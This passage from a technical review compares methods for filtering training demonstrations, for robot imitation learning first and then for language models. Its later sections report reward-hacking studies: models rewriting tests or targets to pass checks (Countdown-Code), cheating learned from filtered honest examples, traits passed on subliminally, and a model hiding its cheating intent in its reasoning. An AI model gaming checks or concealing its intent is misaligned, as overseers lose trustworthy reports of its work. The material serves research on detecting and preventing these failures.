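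Duration is a strong clue to operator proficiency in this kind of data. *RoboDrop* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tried to identify proficient operators' demonstrations in four tasks from the same benchmark. Ranking by duration alone put a proficient operator's demonstration ahead of someone else's in 84% of pairs on average. This beat four methods that were more elaborate, and only *RoboDrop*'s own method did better, at 88%. L2D's comparison did not include ranking by duration, so it is unclear how much the rest of its method adds.

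A bigger limitation is that the critic was trained on the same labels used to judge its choices. If the labellers preferred showy movements, a critic that copied this preference would score higher for it. The robot's success rate is an independent check, but it reveals a bias only when the bias makes the robot fail.

The labels also seem to reflect the operator's skill more than the quality of each demonstration. Xu and colleagues describe the 100 good demonstrations per task as the work of proficient operators, and each operator supplied 50. In the test with new operators, the labelled half would then contain one good, one okay and one bad operator. The critic would have no way to distinguish the good operator's habits, such as tilting the gripper, from quality. But it also identified the good operator in the other half, so it must have learned more than one person's quirks, unless the two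 operators shared them.

### Real robots and small numbers

In a cube-stacking task on a real robot arm, 97% of the demonstrations L2D selected were high quality, compared with 33% of those selected at random. The policy trained on L2D's selection succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 5 of 10 for the policy trained on the random selection.

Ten attempts per policy give only weak evidence that one is better. A policy that succeeds 8 times in 10 could have a true success rate from about 44% to 97%, and one that succeeds 5 times could have a rate from about 19% to 81%. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large in L2D's favour would still occur about 17% of the time.

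In a second real task, lifting an object, 45% of L2D's picks were of high quality, against 33% for random selection, yet success rose from 30% to 53%. The difference in quality seems too small to explain the whole increase. The results were more consistent for a new set of simulated Square demonstrations, where 95% of L2D's picks were of high quality, against 37% for random selection, and success was 32% against 10%. L2D did better than random selection in every task, which is stronger evidence than the cube stacking result alone.

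### Weighting by progress: SARM and SARM2

L2D keeps or drops whole demonstrations. SARM, Chen and colleagues' T-shirt-folding system, weights short sequences of actions by how much they advance the task, so it first needs a measure of progress.

Elapsed time is a poor measure, because some operators need much longer than others to flatten the shirt. The same flattened shirt could then count as 20% done in one recording and 80% in another. SARM's annotators instead mark where each stage begins and ends. If stage k takes up an average share α(k) of a recording, then a moment that lies a fraction τ of the way through stage k has

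progress = α(1) + … + α(k − 1) + α(k) τ.

Suppose picking up the shirt takes 10% of an average recording, flattening it 50%, folding it 30% and putting it away 10%. Halfway through folding, progress is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.75 in every recording, however long the flattening took. A network learns to predict this number from camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. Some of its training clips include rewound frames, so it learns that progress can go backwards.

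Let r be the predicted rise in progress over the next run of actions, and let μ and σ be the running average and standard deviation of r. The weight is

- 1 if r is above a threshold κ,
- (r − μ + 2σ) / 4σ, limited to between 0 and 1, if r lies between 0 and κ,
- 0 if r is negative.

With μ = σ = 0.02, SARM gives a pause (r = 0) a weight of 0.25 and even the slightest step back a weight of zero. A drawback is that SARM may discard the first move of a recovery, as when an operator briefly loses progress by letting go of a badly gripped sleeve to try again.

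Chen and colleagues had 200 hours of folding demonstrations. They compared SARM's weights with plain cloning, with a simple rule that kept only demonstrations under two minutes, and with weights from ReWiND, an earlier progress model:

| Training data | Flat shirt | Crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 hours | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Only demonstrations under two minutes (20 hours) | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
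| All 200 hours, ReWiND weights | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| All 200 hours, SARM weights | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

For flat shirts, filtering demonstrations by duration gave most of the benefit, and SARM's advantage over this method could be due to chance. Filtering by duration did not help with crumpled shirts. A person takes one to three minutes to fold one, so the two-minute limit probably removed many of the hardest cases, which were the most important for training the policy.

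The accuracy of the scoring model also mattered. When the researchers used each model to sort 36 robot attempts into successes, partial successes and failures, SARM classified 35 correctly and ReWiND 27. With crumpled shirts, ReWiND's weights led to less than half as many successes as SARM's.

A progress score doesn't measure whether people would like the way the robot folds, so a gentle fold and a rough one can earn the same score. This keeps out many of the tastes a judge would bring, but progress scores have a systematic bias towards speed. An operator who folds in 30 seconds makes twice as much progress per action as one who folds equally well in 60, so the faster operator's actions get at least as much weight. The policy can therefore end up favouring speed even though no judge expressed that preference. People also decide what the stages are and which recordings contain mistakes too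 serious for training the progress model.

SARM needs new annotations for every task. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) replaced the task-specific stages with 21 basic actions that recur across tasks, such as pulling and pouring. One network recognises the current action, and its output determines which parts of a second network estimate the time remaining. On ten tasks, the average squared error was 0.020, which is 44% lower than ReWiND's 0.036. The headline figure of 80% holds only for the comparison with general-purpose models such as Robometer.

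Weighted cloning with SARM2 again beat plain cloning. Successes rose from 1 to 6 out of 12 when folding flat shorts, from 0 to 5 out of 12 with crumpled shorts, and from 4 to 10 out of 20 when wiping a whiteboard. Reinforcement learning on the same demonstrations did about equally well (7, 4 and 10). The robot reached 12 of 12, 8 of 12 and 18 of 20 only after three rounds of practice in which it learned from its own scored attempts. The reported rise from 58% to 100% on flat shorts starts from the policy already trained with reinforcement learning, so it does not measure the effect of weighting.

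### Scores from the robot's own attempts

*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* illustrates its objection to human ratings with the example of picking up a spoon by the edge of its bowl. This grip works for a person, but the spoon tends to slip out of a robot's gripper.

The Demo-SCORE method starts by training a policy on all the demonstrations and having the robot try the task at several points during training. Fewer than 100 attempts can be enough. A very small network then learns to predict from the robot's state whether an attempt will succeed. The researchers choose the version of this network that predicts best on attempts from the end of the policy's training, to avoid one that has memorised a particular batch of attempts. They run it over the original demonstrations and keep those whose average predicted success is above the average for the attempts it learned from. Policies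 trained on the demonstrations they kept succeeded 15 to 35 percentage points more often than policies trained on all of them.

Demo-SCORE can discard demonstrations that the robot needs. For example, a robot might fail whenever the cube is on the far left because only five demonstrations covered that area. The network learns that this position predicts failure, and the filter may then discard those five demonstrations, which makes the problem worse.

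CUPID, by Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, tries to trace each outcome to the demonstrations that caused it. It asks how the policy's expected result J would change if training gave a demonstration ξ slightly more weight:

influence(ξ) = −∇J · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(ξ).

Here ∇ℓ(ξ) is the gradient of the cloning loss on that demonstration, and H describes the curvature of the total loss. The product −H⁻¹∇ℓ(ξ) is the direction in which the extra weight would move the policy's parameters, and ∇J converts that movement into a change in expected result. To estimate this change, the researchers record some of the robot's attempts and work out how much each demonstration raised the probability of each action the robot took. They add these contributions if the attempt succeeded and subtract them if it failed.

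In the cube example, the robot's bad moves on the left probably came from demonstrations recorded elsewhere, so CUPID should trace them to those demonstrations. Agia and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on a simulated benchmark using less than a third of the data, selected this way. They also report that CUPID can separate out misleading correlations in demonstrations, a problem similar to that of the tilted gripper. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents the same technique as a way to diagnose failures as well as clean data.

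The formula is exact only for a tiny change in the weight of one demonstration, so it is only an approximation when two thirds of a dataset is removed. Two demonstrations may each look dispensable only because the other is still in the dataset.

### Scores from trusted examples

Other methods avoid test runs by comparing demonstrations with a small set that somebody has already checked. Quality over Quantity (QoQ), which Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, introduced in March, looks at how each recorded action would change the policy. If g is the gradient of log π for an action, scaled to length 1, then

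score(s, a) = the largest value of g(s, a) · g(s′, a′) over all trusted pairs (s′, a′).

A high score means that learning the action changes the policy in nearly the same direction as learning at least one trusted action. Lee and colleagues take the largest value instead of the average because comparing a grasp with a trusted reaching movement gives little evidence of whether the grasp is good.

They first selected individual actions, but this picked too many grasping moments and dropped much of the reaching. They then averaged the scores over each demonstration and kept or dropped it whole, which preserved more of the task and gave better policies. This is the opposite of SARM's choice and has the opposite drawback, because it discards the good stretches of poor demonstrations.

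In simulation, QoQ separated 100 successful demonstrations from 100 failed ones almost perfectly, and the resulting policy succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 76% for the best rival method. With a real robot grasping bananas, the success rates were 87% and 57%. But the bad demonstrations were all failures, so checking the outcomes would also have caught them. The researchers also kept as many demonstrations as there were successes, a number an engineer often doesn't know.

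RoboDrop, from September 2026, looks for subtler faults, such as camera images that lag behind the recorded actions. It compares each action's gradient with those of trusted actions from similar-looking moments in the same kind of task. It does this while the policy is learning, because an action that helps early in training may not help later. Xu and colleagues tested it on four real tasks with 100 demonstrations each, 80 of them by proficient operators, and ran 20 trials per task:

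| Method | Successes in 80 trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 28 | 35% |
| Scizor (flags poor progress and repetition) | 36 | 45% |
| QoQ | 37 | 46.25% |
| DataMIL (estimates the effect on trusted data) | 39 | 48.75% |
| Behavior Retrieval (similarity to trusted data) | 47 | 58.75% |
| RoboDrop | 51 | 63.75% |

Each filter removed 20% of the demonstrations. RoboDrop's advantage over no filter is far too large to be luck, but its lead over Behavior Retrieval is only four successes. Removing 10% gave a success rate of 50% and removing 30% gave 61.25%, so leaving bad demonstrations in hurt performance more than throwing some good ones out. RoboDrop can also set the cut-off automatically by testing whether two bell curves fit the scores better than one. That version needs no estimate of how many demonstrations are bad, and it reached 67.5%.

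The ranking of the other methods is less reliable. QoQ beat Behavior Retrieval by 30 points in Lee and colleagues' experiments, but here it scored 12.5 points lower. Each team's method came first in its own comparison, and the tasks and faults differed.

Filtering with trusted examples still depends on human taste, because someone chooses the examples and the filter then gives higher scores to demonstrations that resemble them. If everyone who recorded the examples tilts the gripper, a sound demonstration with a straight gripper may score lower.

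### Plausible measures that do worse than random selection

Agia and colleagues found that choosing demonstrations by intuitive measures of quality sometimes produced worse policies than choosing them at random. This can happen when a measure keeps a larger share of the faulty demonstrations than of the good ones. For instance, a filter that favors smooth movement may keep a demonstration that moves smoothly to the wrong place and drop a good one that contains a correction.

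Xu and colleagues' simulations show that a measure that finds one kind of fault can do little better than chance on another. They corrupted a tenth of the demonstrations and tested whether each method ranked the intact ones higher. Scizor did so in slightly under 48% of pairs, a little worse than chance. Duration managed 53%, even though it had worked well for telling skilled operators from unskilled ones. QoQ and DataMIL ranked every pair correctly when the recorded actions were wrong, but only 62% and 69% when the actions were right and their timing was off.

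Lee and colleagues saw a larger failure when they tested whether a robot could pick up a banana after training on recordings of other objects. A policy trained on the half of the data that Behavior Retrieval chose succeeded 20% of the time, less often than a policy trained on all of it. A policy trained on the half that QoQ chose succeeded 93% of the time. Part of the drop with Behavior Retrieval may come from having less data, and training a policy on a random half would have shown how much.

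A random-removal control is easy to run in simulation. Xu and colleagues started from an average success rate of 84.0% on their data with timing faults. Removing a random tenth of the data gave 83.4%, while removing the tenth that RoboDrop scored lowest gave 91.6%. They ran no random control on the real robots.

### Should an engineer drop bad demonstrations or use them?

Filtering out bad demonstrations discards information about what not to do. In *Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning* (2023), Bu and colleagues argue for using that information. Their method, CIQL, gives each recorded step a confidence score and learns how valuable each action is. They found that penalising noisy steps matched human intent better than filtering them out.

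Penalizing bad demonstrations instead of dropping them matters most where good examples are missing. At the junction where 70 demonstrations turn left and 30 hit the wall, dropping the 30 is enough to produce a policy that always turns left. But if all the demonstrations at another junction hit the wall, dropping them leaves no training data for that junction, and the policy may still hit the wall. Penalizing them at least trains the policy to avoid the wall, though it doesn't provide a correct route.

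Penalties are harder to control in plain cloning. If a bad action has a negative weight, its term in the loss falls without limit as the action's probability approaches zero. Training can then keep lowering that probability even as everything else gets worse, so the engineer has to cap the penalty.

Lee and colleagues used a robot's failures to select demonstrations, which is safer than including the failures in the policy's loss. The robot tried to open a cabinet 20 times, succeeding 5 times and failing 15 times. The researchers scored 150 demonstrations higher for resembling the successes and lower for resembling the failures, then trained a policy on only the 100 with the highest scores. It did better than a policy trained on all 150.

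Advantage-filtered cloning, by contrast, discards almost all the data. It first learns from recorded rewards how well each action usually turns out, then clones an action only if that value beats the average for the situation. In the earlier example, the gamble is worth 10 on average and the safe action is worth 20, so the average for the situation is 15. The filter keeps the safe action and drops every gamble, including those that happened to yield 100.

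*A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets* (Grigsby and Qi, 2021) tested advantage filtering on simulated tasks in which bad actions outnumbered expert ones by nearly 65 to 1. The method could still learn strong policies once Grigsby and Qi changed the training procedure to seek out the rare good actions. By the formula for the remaining error share, a filter must keep good actions at about 65 times the rate of bad ones to reach an even mixture, so the value estimates must have been very accurate.

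Conditions are rarely this favourable on real robots. Chen and colleagues note in the SARM paper that such methods often assume full knowledge of the robot's surroundings and a well-trained value model, and that nobody had shown them to work on long real-world tasks with camera input. When the scores are less accurate, dropping low-scoring demonstrations is safer than penalising them, because wrongly dropping a good demonstration only removes it from the data, whereas penalising it would teach the policy to avoid it.

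## What have experiments with language models shown?

A robot demonstration takes a minute or more of a person's time, while a language model can write thirty answers to a question in seconds. Developers of language models therefore usually have a model write the candidates, often the same model they are about to train, and filter those rather than a fixed stock of human examples. Dropping a good answer by mistake does little harm, because the model can write another. But if a bad answer gets through, the harm can be far greater than its share of the data would suggest, at least when reinforcement learning comes later.

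### Rejection sampling in practice

In Lambert's description of rejection sampling, the developer first chooses M prompts and trains a preference model. The language model then writes N answers to each prompt, the preference model scores all M × N of them, and the developer fine-tunes the original model on the best answers, using the ordinary cloning loss.

Filtering is only useful if the answers to a prompt differ, so developers sample with some randomness, typically at a "temperature" between 0.7 and 1.0 (a temperature of 0 would give the same answer nearly every time). Developers can most easily get prompts from the earlier round of fine-tuning, but reusing them can cause overfitting. Some developers also pool answers from several models. If the preference model scores one model's style higher, a larger share of the filtered data will come from that model.

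The term "rejection sampling" comes from statistics, where it means keeping each random draw with a probability calculated so that the kept draws follow a chosen distribution. The version used for language models keeps the high-scoring samples without calculating such probabilities.

Filtering with a preference model is about as old as preference models for chat assistants. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) mentions filtering as one use for such models, and reinforcement learning as a more powerful one. OpenAI's WebGPT, which searched the web to answer questions, generated several answers and returned the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-n, leaves the model itself unchanged. Meta also fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat (2023) on answers selected this way. Lambert calls this approach, known as rejection sampling, one of the least documented methods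 in the field, with no standard implementation and no clear published settings for the fine-tuning step.

### The best answer to each prompt, or the best pairs overall

The earlier table of five prompts showed that keeping the highest-scoring prompt–answer pairs overall can leave a prompt with no answer, and that keeping the best answer to each prompt avoids this.

Which rule selects better answers depends on how much scores vary between prompts for reasons unrelated to answer quality. Suppose a score is the sum of a prompt effect and the answer's quality relative to other answers to that prompt. Both follow bell curves, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. The developer draws four answers per prompt and keeps a quarter of them.

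| Standard deviation of the prompt effect | Gain in quality, best per prompt | Gain in quality, best pairs overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 | 1.27 |
| 0.7 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.57 |

If scores are comparable across prompts, selecting the highest-scoring answers overall works better than selecting within each prompt, because it can keep two good answers to one prompt and none to another. Once the prompt affects scores as much as answer quality does, much of the overall selection is based on the prompt instead of the quality of the answer. The Bradley-Terry loss does not ensure that scores are comparable across prompts.

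Lambert recommends testing either rule against a random control. His companion code for grade-school mathematics trains one model on the selected answers and another on the same number of randomly chosen ones, with a separate control for each rule. The control matters because fine-tuning on any of the model's own answers may change its accuracy. If the model trained on selected answers does no better than the one trained on random answers, the preference model has not helped on that task.

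### A documented pipeline

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe their filter in unusual detail in *OffSeeker*. They wanted an agent that answers hard questions through long web searches. Reinforcement learning was slow and expensive. A trial run of 50 steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. Instead, they had proprietary models attempt a large set of synthetic questions, filtered the recordings, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the 33,000 that remained.

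A recording had to pass five checks in order:

1. No search or other tool call returned an error or an empty result.
2. Every message followed the required format.
3. The recording was between 8,192 and 131,072 tokens long.
4. The final answer matched the known answer in meaning, according to a language model.
5. A language model that read the whole recording found none of six faults, such as invented search results, a plausible solution with wrong reasoning underneath, or a belief that the agent kept after finding evidence against it.

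The last check examines much more than the final answer. The first has a drawback similar to the loss of recoveries in robot data, because it throws out the recording of an agent that met a failed search and found another way, even though websites fail in real use too. The third check deliberately removes short solutions from the synthetic tasks because Zhou and colleagues regard them as signs of an easy question, but this also removes examples of an agent finding an answer quickly.

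The fine-tuned model answered 24.2% of questions correctly on BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese web-search benchmark. WebSailor-32B, a model four times as large, scored only slightly higher, at 25.5%. Zhou and colleagues then had their model attempt each task several times and used a language model to score the attempts. They paired the two best with the two worst and trained on about 21,000 such pairs with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better attempt relative to the worse one. Scores rose on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The BrowseComp-ZH score reached 26.6%, still below the 31.8% of WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with reinforcement learning.

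These results show that a filtered dataset can produce a competitive agent, but not how much the filter contributed. The comparisons vary the amount of data, context length and model size, but none removes any of the five checks or replaces the filtered selection with a random one.

### Where on the scale the scores are reliable

A preference model may be accurate in one part of its scoring range and poor in another. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, checked for this in programming, where tests can show whether an answer is correct. They sampled ten answers to each of 164 problems, grouped answers with similar scores, and compared each group's average score with its success rate. They repeated this ten times. The success rate at a given score was consistent for high and low scores but varied much more for scores in the middle.

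The preference model is least reliable at middling scores, so a filter that keeps only high scores mostly avoids those cases. Best-of-n is more affected because it must keep an answer to every prompt, and the best candidate for a hard problem may have a middling score. Zhang and colleagues also found that their preference model became less accurate on competition problems, where it often had to choose between two answers that both contained errors.

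They then asked which answers to use in reinforcement learning, and measured reliability with R², the share of the variation in actual success that a straight-line prediction from the score explains. R² was 0.89 with all answers, 0.95 with only the best and worst answer to each prompt, and 0.45 with only the best.

The last figure may be low partly because rejection sampling keeps a narrow range of scores, which lowers R² even if the scores are just as accurate. Suppose actual quality equals the score plus an error, the scores have a variance of 1, and the errors have a variance of 0.25. R² is then 1/1.25, or 0.8. If a developer keeps only a narrow band of scores with a variance of 0.25, R² falls to 0.25/0.5, or 0.5, although the errors are the same size. Keeping only the highest and lowest scores widens the spread and raises R². A low R² among the best answers therefore doesn't mean that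 selecting them by rejection sampling was a mistake.

Training results are more informative. Each number in this table is the percentage of programming problems the model solved at its first attempt.

| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 74.2 | 70.8 | 15.2 |
| Rejection sampling, best answer per prompt (RAFT) | 76.9 | 71.3 | 17.8 |
| Repeated imitation of best-of-n (BOND) | 80.8 | 75.2 | 30.0 |
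| Reinforcement learning, all answers | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, best answers only | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, best and worst answers | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |

After one round of rejection sampling, the model solved about four more problems than the starting model on HumanEval, two more on MBPP and four more on LeetCode, gains that could easily be due to chance. Repeating the process, which the next section covers, helped far more. Zhang and colleagues report each method's best result from five passes through the data, so all the trained models may look slightly better than they are.

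In reinforcement learning, keeping only the best answers removed nearly all the benefit, because the algorithm also needs examples of what to avoid. Plain cloning doesn't benefit from those examples unless the data marks them as bad.

### Dropping low-scored text or labelling it

A developer can label each piece of text with its score, train on all of it, and then supply the label for a high score when the model is in use. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared this method, called conditional training, with filtering and several other objectives. The comparison covered pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text from the internet.

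Conditional training cut the rate of undesirable text by up to a factor of ten, even when the researchers chose prompts to provoke it, and the model did as well on other tasks as one pretrained in the ordinary way. It was also Pareto-optimal among the methods they tried, meaning that no other method was better in one respect without being worse in another, though filtering was not necessarily worse in every respect. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a later account of the work, concludes that text people dislike should stay in the training data while the model learns what they prefer.

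With unlimited data and a perfect learner, labelling the data for conditional training would produce the same policy as filtering it. When the developer asks for a high score, conditional training reproduces the filtered distribution, as does the return-conditioned imitation described earlier.

The advantage must come from what a real network learns during training. An offensive forum post still contains grammar and facts, and a program with a bug still shows how most of a program fits together. A network that sees this text with a "bad" label can learn these things, as well as how good and bad text differ. The argument is strongest for pretraining, where dropping text means losing knowledge, and weaker for rejection sampling, where the model itself wrote the rejected answers.

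Labelling the data instead of filtering it can't correct a bias in the preference model's scores. If the model gives long or overconfident text high scores, that text will be labelled "good", just as a filter would have kept it.

OffSeeker improved after a second training stage that used low-scored attempts for contrast, but no version was given the same amount of extra training on good attempts alone. Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked better when the worst answers were included. Both results support using bad examples when the training method treats them as bad, though the next experiment includes a case in which removing them worked better.

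### Countdown-Code: what 1% of cheating can do

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied a filter that accepts cheating. In their task, based on the number game Countdown, the model might have to reach 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10, using each exactly once. It receives one file for its solution and another with the test that checks it, and can edit both. The model can solve the problem by writing an arithmetic expression, or cheat by changing the target to a number it can reach or rewriting the test to accept anything.

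The researchers could measure both outcomes exactly. A solution earned the proxy reward if the test passed, and the true reward only if the expression solved the original problem. They counted a passing test with a wrong solution as reward hacking, or cheating.

Researchers first collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which sometimes cheated without being asked to when it could find no solution. They then applied a common filter, keeping only the solutions that passed their tests. Of the 15,599 that remained, about 1.2% (some 190) were cheats. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on this set, then trained them further with reinforcement learning on new problems, rewarding them for passing the tests.

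In earlier runs of the same reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning step, only two of eight models learned to cheat. With fine-tuning, some of the others learned to cheat too. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B began reinforcement learning with almost no cheating and ended with cheating rates above 80%. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of problems when it always chose its most probable output. It solved fewer problems honestly as its cheating increased.

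Some models were less affected. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that smaller models may be less susceptible. However, they fine-tuned all the parameters of the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, for the larger ones, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of training method.

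The best evidence that the 1.2% of the data containing cheats mattered comes from an experiment that removed it. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the problems without cheating, the best result of any remedy they tried.

Inoculation prompting is an alternative that resembles labelling. The developer tells the model during reinforcement learning that it may exploit the loophole, then removes that permission from the prompt after training. The model cheated almost every time during training but hardly ever after the permission was removed. However, its ability to solve problems honestly declined early in training and only partly recovered. For this task, removing the bad examples before training worked better.

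### How many cheats, and what share of the data?

In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the dataset at 2,000 examples and replaced honest solutions with cheats until cheats made up 5%, 10% or 20% of it. They then trained three models of about 3 billion parameters each. All three cheated earlier when the share of cheats was higher. Cheating reached about 80% in Llama-3.2-3B at every share. In the other two models, it levelled off at about 19% and 40% when cheats made up 5% of the data, and at roughly 45% to 52% at the higher shares.

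This experiment did not include a 1% condition, so the claim that 1% is enough rests on the larger dataset. It also had no condition without cheats, which matters because Qwen2.5-3B had learned to cheat about 60% of the time through reinforcement learning alone. With 5% contamination, its cheating rate levelled off at 19%, so the 95% of the data without cheats may have kept it from cheating more.

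Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the share of cheats rather than their number. The second experiment can't separate the two, because doubling the share in a dataset of fixed size also doubles the number. But across the two experiments, fewer cheats did more harm when they formed a larger share. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after training on about 190 cheats among 15,599 examples in the first, and reached about 80% after training on only 100 among 2,000 in the second. The models in the second experiment also trained on fewer honest examples, which may explain some of the difference.

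The behavior spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, the researchers showed models some of the tests and counted the solutions that just copied the expected outputs. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of such solutions among those that passed the visible tests rose from 3% to 38% over the whole training process. The exact figures are uncertain because a language model classified the solutions, and it agreed only moderately to substantially with human raters.

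### What this demands of a filter

The test-based filter worked by the usual measures, but it kept every cheat, because passing the test is part of the definition of a cheat. It dropped about 400 of the 16,000 solutions. If all of those were faulty, it reduced the error share from about 3.7% to 1.2%, with an average ψ of about 0.32. That average combines a ψ of 0 for failed solutions with a ψ of 1 for cheats. As with the early releases in the cube-stacking example, the filter removed the other faults and made cheats slightly more common among the solutions that remained.

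A stricter version of the same filter wouldn't help, and best-of-n could make things worse on hard problems. Suppose a model solves a problem honestly in 10% of attempts, cheats in 5% and fails in the rest. A third of the passing answers are then cheats, and the test can't distinguish them from the honest ones.

According to the formula for the remaining error share, a filter that keeps every honest solution needs a ψ of about 0.08 for cheats specifically to reduce their share from 1.2% to 0.1%. If the source cheats in 10% of attempts, the same target requires a ψ of about 0.009, so the filter must miss fewer than one cheat in a hundred. The 0.1% target is itself arbitrary, because the researchers tested only 1.2% and zero contamination for the model that went from almost no cheating to 96%, and the safe level could lie anywhere between.

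How much a fault in the filtered data matters depends on the training that follows. A policy that only imitates would cheat at about the rate in its data, and Khalifa and colleagues' models cheated very little after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then rewarded a cheat as much as a solution, and a cheat works on every problem. Filtering can make a fault at most 1/q times as common, but that limit applies only to the filtered data, so a later training stage can make the fault more common still.

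### Cheating learned from honest answers

An exact check could at least find the cheating answers in Countdown-Code. However, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* mentions a 2025 experiment that created "a reward hacker despite perfect labeling". Every cheating answer had been removed from the training data, but the model still learned to cheat more.

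The task was to write short programs. Each prompt included some tests, one with a wrong expected result, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case specially. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pass the tests even if that meant doing so. It cheated this way in 28% of its answers. The researchers drew ten answers per problem, used a language model to pick out honest ones, then checked the result by hand and found two or three cheats that the language model had missed. The final set had 146 examples, each with written reasoning followed by an honest program.

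They then fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the instruction to pass the tests at all costs, and another with that instruction removed, as though the model had written the same answers to a neutral prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the first copy cheated less than the original model, as expected, but the second cheated significantly more.

The likely explanation is the reasoning in the examples, which the filter did not check because it judged only the final program. The researchers found that 50% of the honest examples mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. In one honest example, the model considered working around the incorrect tests, then decided to write the correct logic first.

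A made-up example shows how this could raise cheating. Suppose that under a neutral prompt the model thinks about passing the tests in 10% of attempts and cheats in half of those, so it cheats in 5% of attempts overall. The encouraging prompt raises the 10% to 50%, so 25% of answers are cheats. After the filter drops them, a third of the remaining examples (25 of 75) contain reasoning about passing the tests. A policy that copied this data perfectly would never cheat. But if training on a small dataset teaches the model how to begin its answers and barely changes how it finishes them, it will think about the tests in a third of attempts and still cheat in half of those, or about 17% of all attempts.

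By the same reasoning, a model that already thinks about tests in most attempts should cheat less after this training. The results fit that prediction. When the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 examples with the instruction removed, cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before the training. Every model still cheated more than it did after training with the instruction left in.

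One objection is that these labels were perfect only for the program. A judge who read the reasoning would have rejected many of the examples, so the experiment may only show the effect of filtering on half of each demonstration. Training on the programs without the reasoning would test this directly. The researchers agreed that this would be informative, but they did not include it as a control. They observed the effect only in this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it.

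Training on honest examples without the instruction produced nearly as much cheating as training only on cheats with the instruction. This comparison is weaker than it looks because, in the second case, the model could learn to cheat when told to, which is little evidence of how it behaves otherwise.

The prompt seems to matter because the policy learns how to respond to a particular situation. An example of cheating shows only obedience if the prompt asked for cheating, which fits the success of inoculation prompting in Countdown-Code. Under a neutral prompt, reasoning focused on tests looks like the model's own habit. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* applies this idea by generating answers under one prompt and training on them under another that is more permissive of bad behaviour, which reduced several kinds of misbehaviour.

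### Traits that the content does not reveal

A judge who reads every demonstration may still miss what a model will learn from it. Cloud and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), gave a language model a trait by telling it, for example, that it was obsessed with cats. This "teacher" then continued sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. A second model, the "student", was trained on the numbers. They never mentioned cats, but the student sometimes acquired the trait, naming the cat as its favourite animal and answering with lines such as "Purrfect!"

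Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. They found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in Gemma-3-4B. Scoring each sequence by its content gives a filter no basis for rejecting the teacher's sequences more often than anyone else's, so the trait passes through the filter unchanged.

The student picks up the trait only sometimes. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the transfer to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains relatively few parameters and that Khalifa and colleagues used for their larger models. If that is right, training all of a model's parameters might avoid the problem. This is harder to settle for OpenAI's models because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

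Subliminal learning is also unlikely to explain all of the cheating in the previous experiment. The researchers expected a purely subliminal effect to disappear when the student and teacher were different models, but the cheating appeared in every model they tried. It was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the examples, so subliminal learning may have contributed in that case.

### What a filter on final answers cannot see

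Let r be the route by which a demonstrator reached an answer and e the answer itself. If the filter looks only at the answer, its keep probability is k(e), the same for every route. Among demonstrations with answer e, the share of route r after filtering is

μ_kept(r | e) = μ(r | e) k(e) / k(e) = μ(r | e).

The filter changes how often each answer appears, but not the mix of reasoning behind each answer. Suppose half of all attempts use sound reasoning and reach the correct answer 90% of the time, while the other half use flawed reasoning and reach it 30% of the time. If the filter keeps every correct answer and removes every wrong one, a quarter of the remaining examples still contain flawed reasoning. More samples won't change that share, and the filter can't be made more accurate because it already makes no mistakes.

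Reducing it further requires judging the reasoning itself, as OffSeeker's fifth check does. The filter then depends on the judge's φ and ψ for faults in reasoning, and those faults are harder to measure than wrong answers. Written reasoning can also mislead. Khalifa and colleagues describe work by Baker and colleagues in which a model under strong pressure from reinforcement learning learned to hide its intention while continuing to cheat. Filtering once puts much less pressure on a model, because it only selects from reasoning that already exists.

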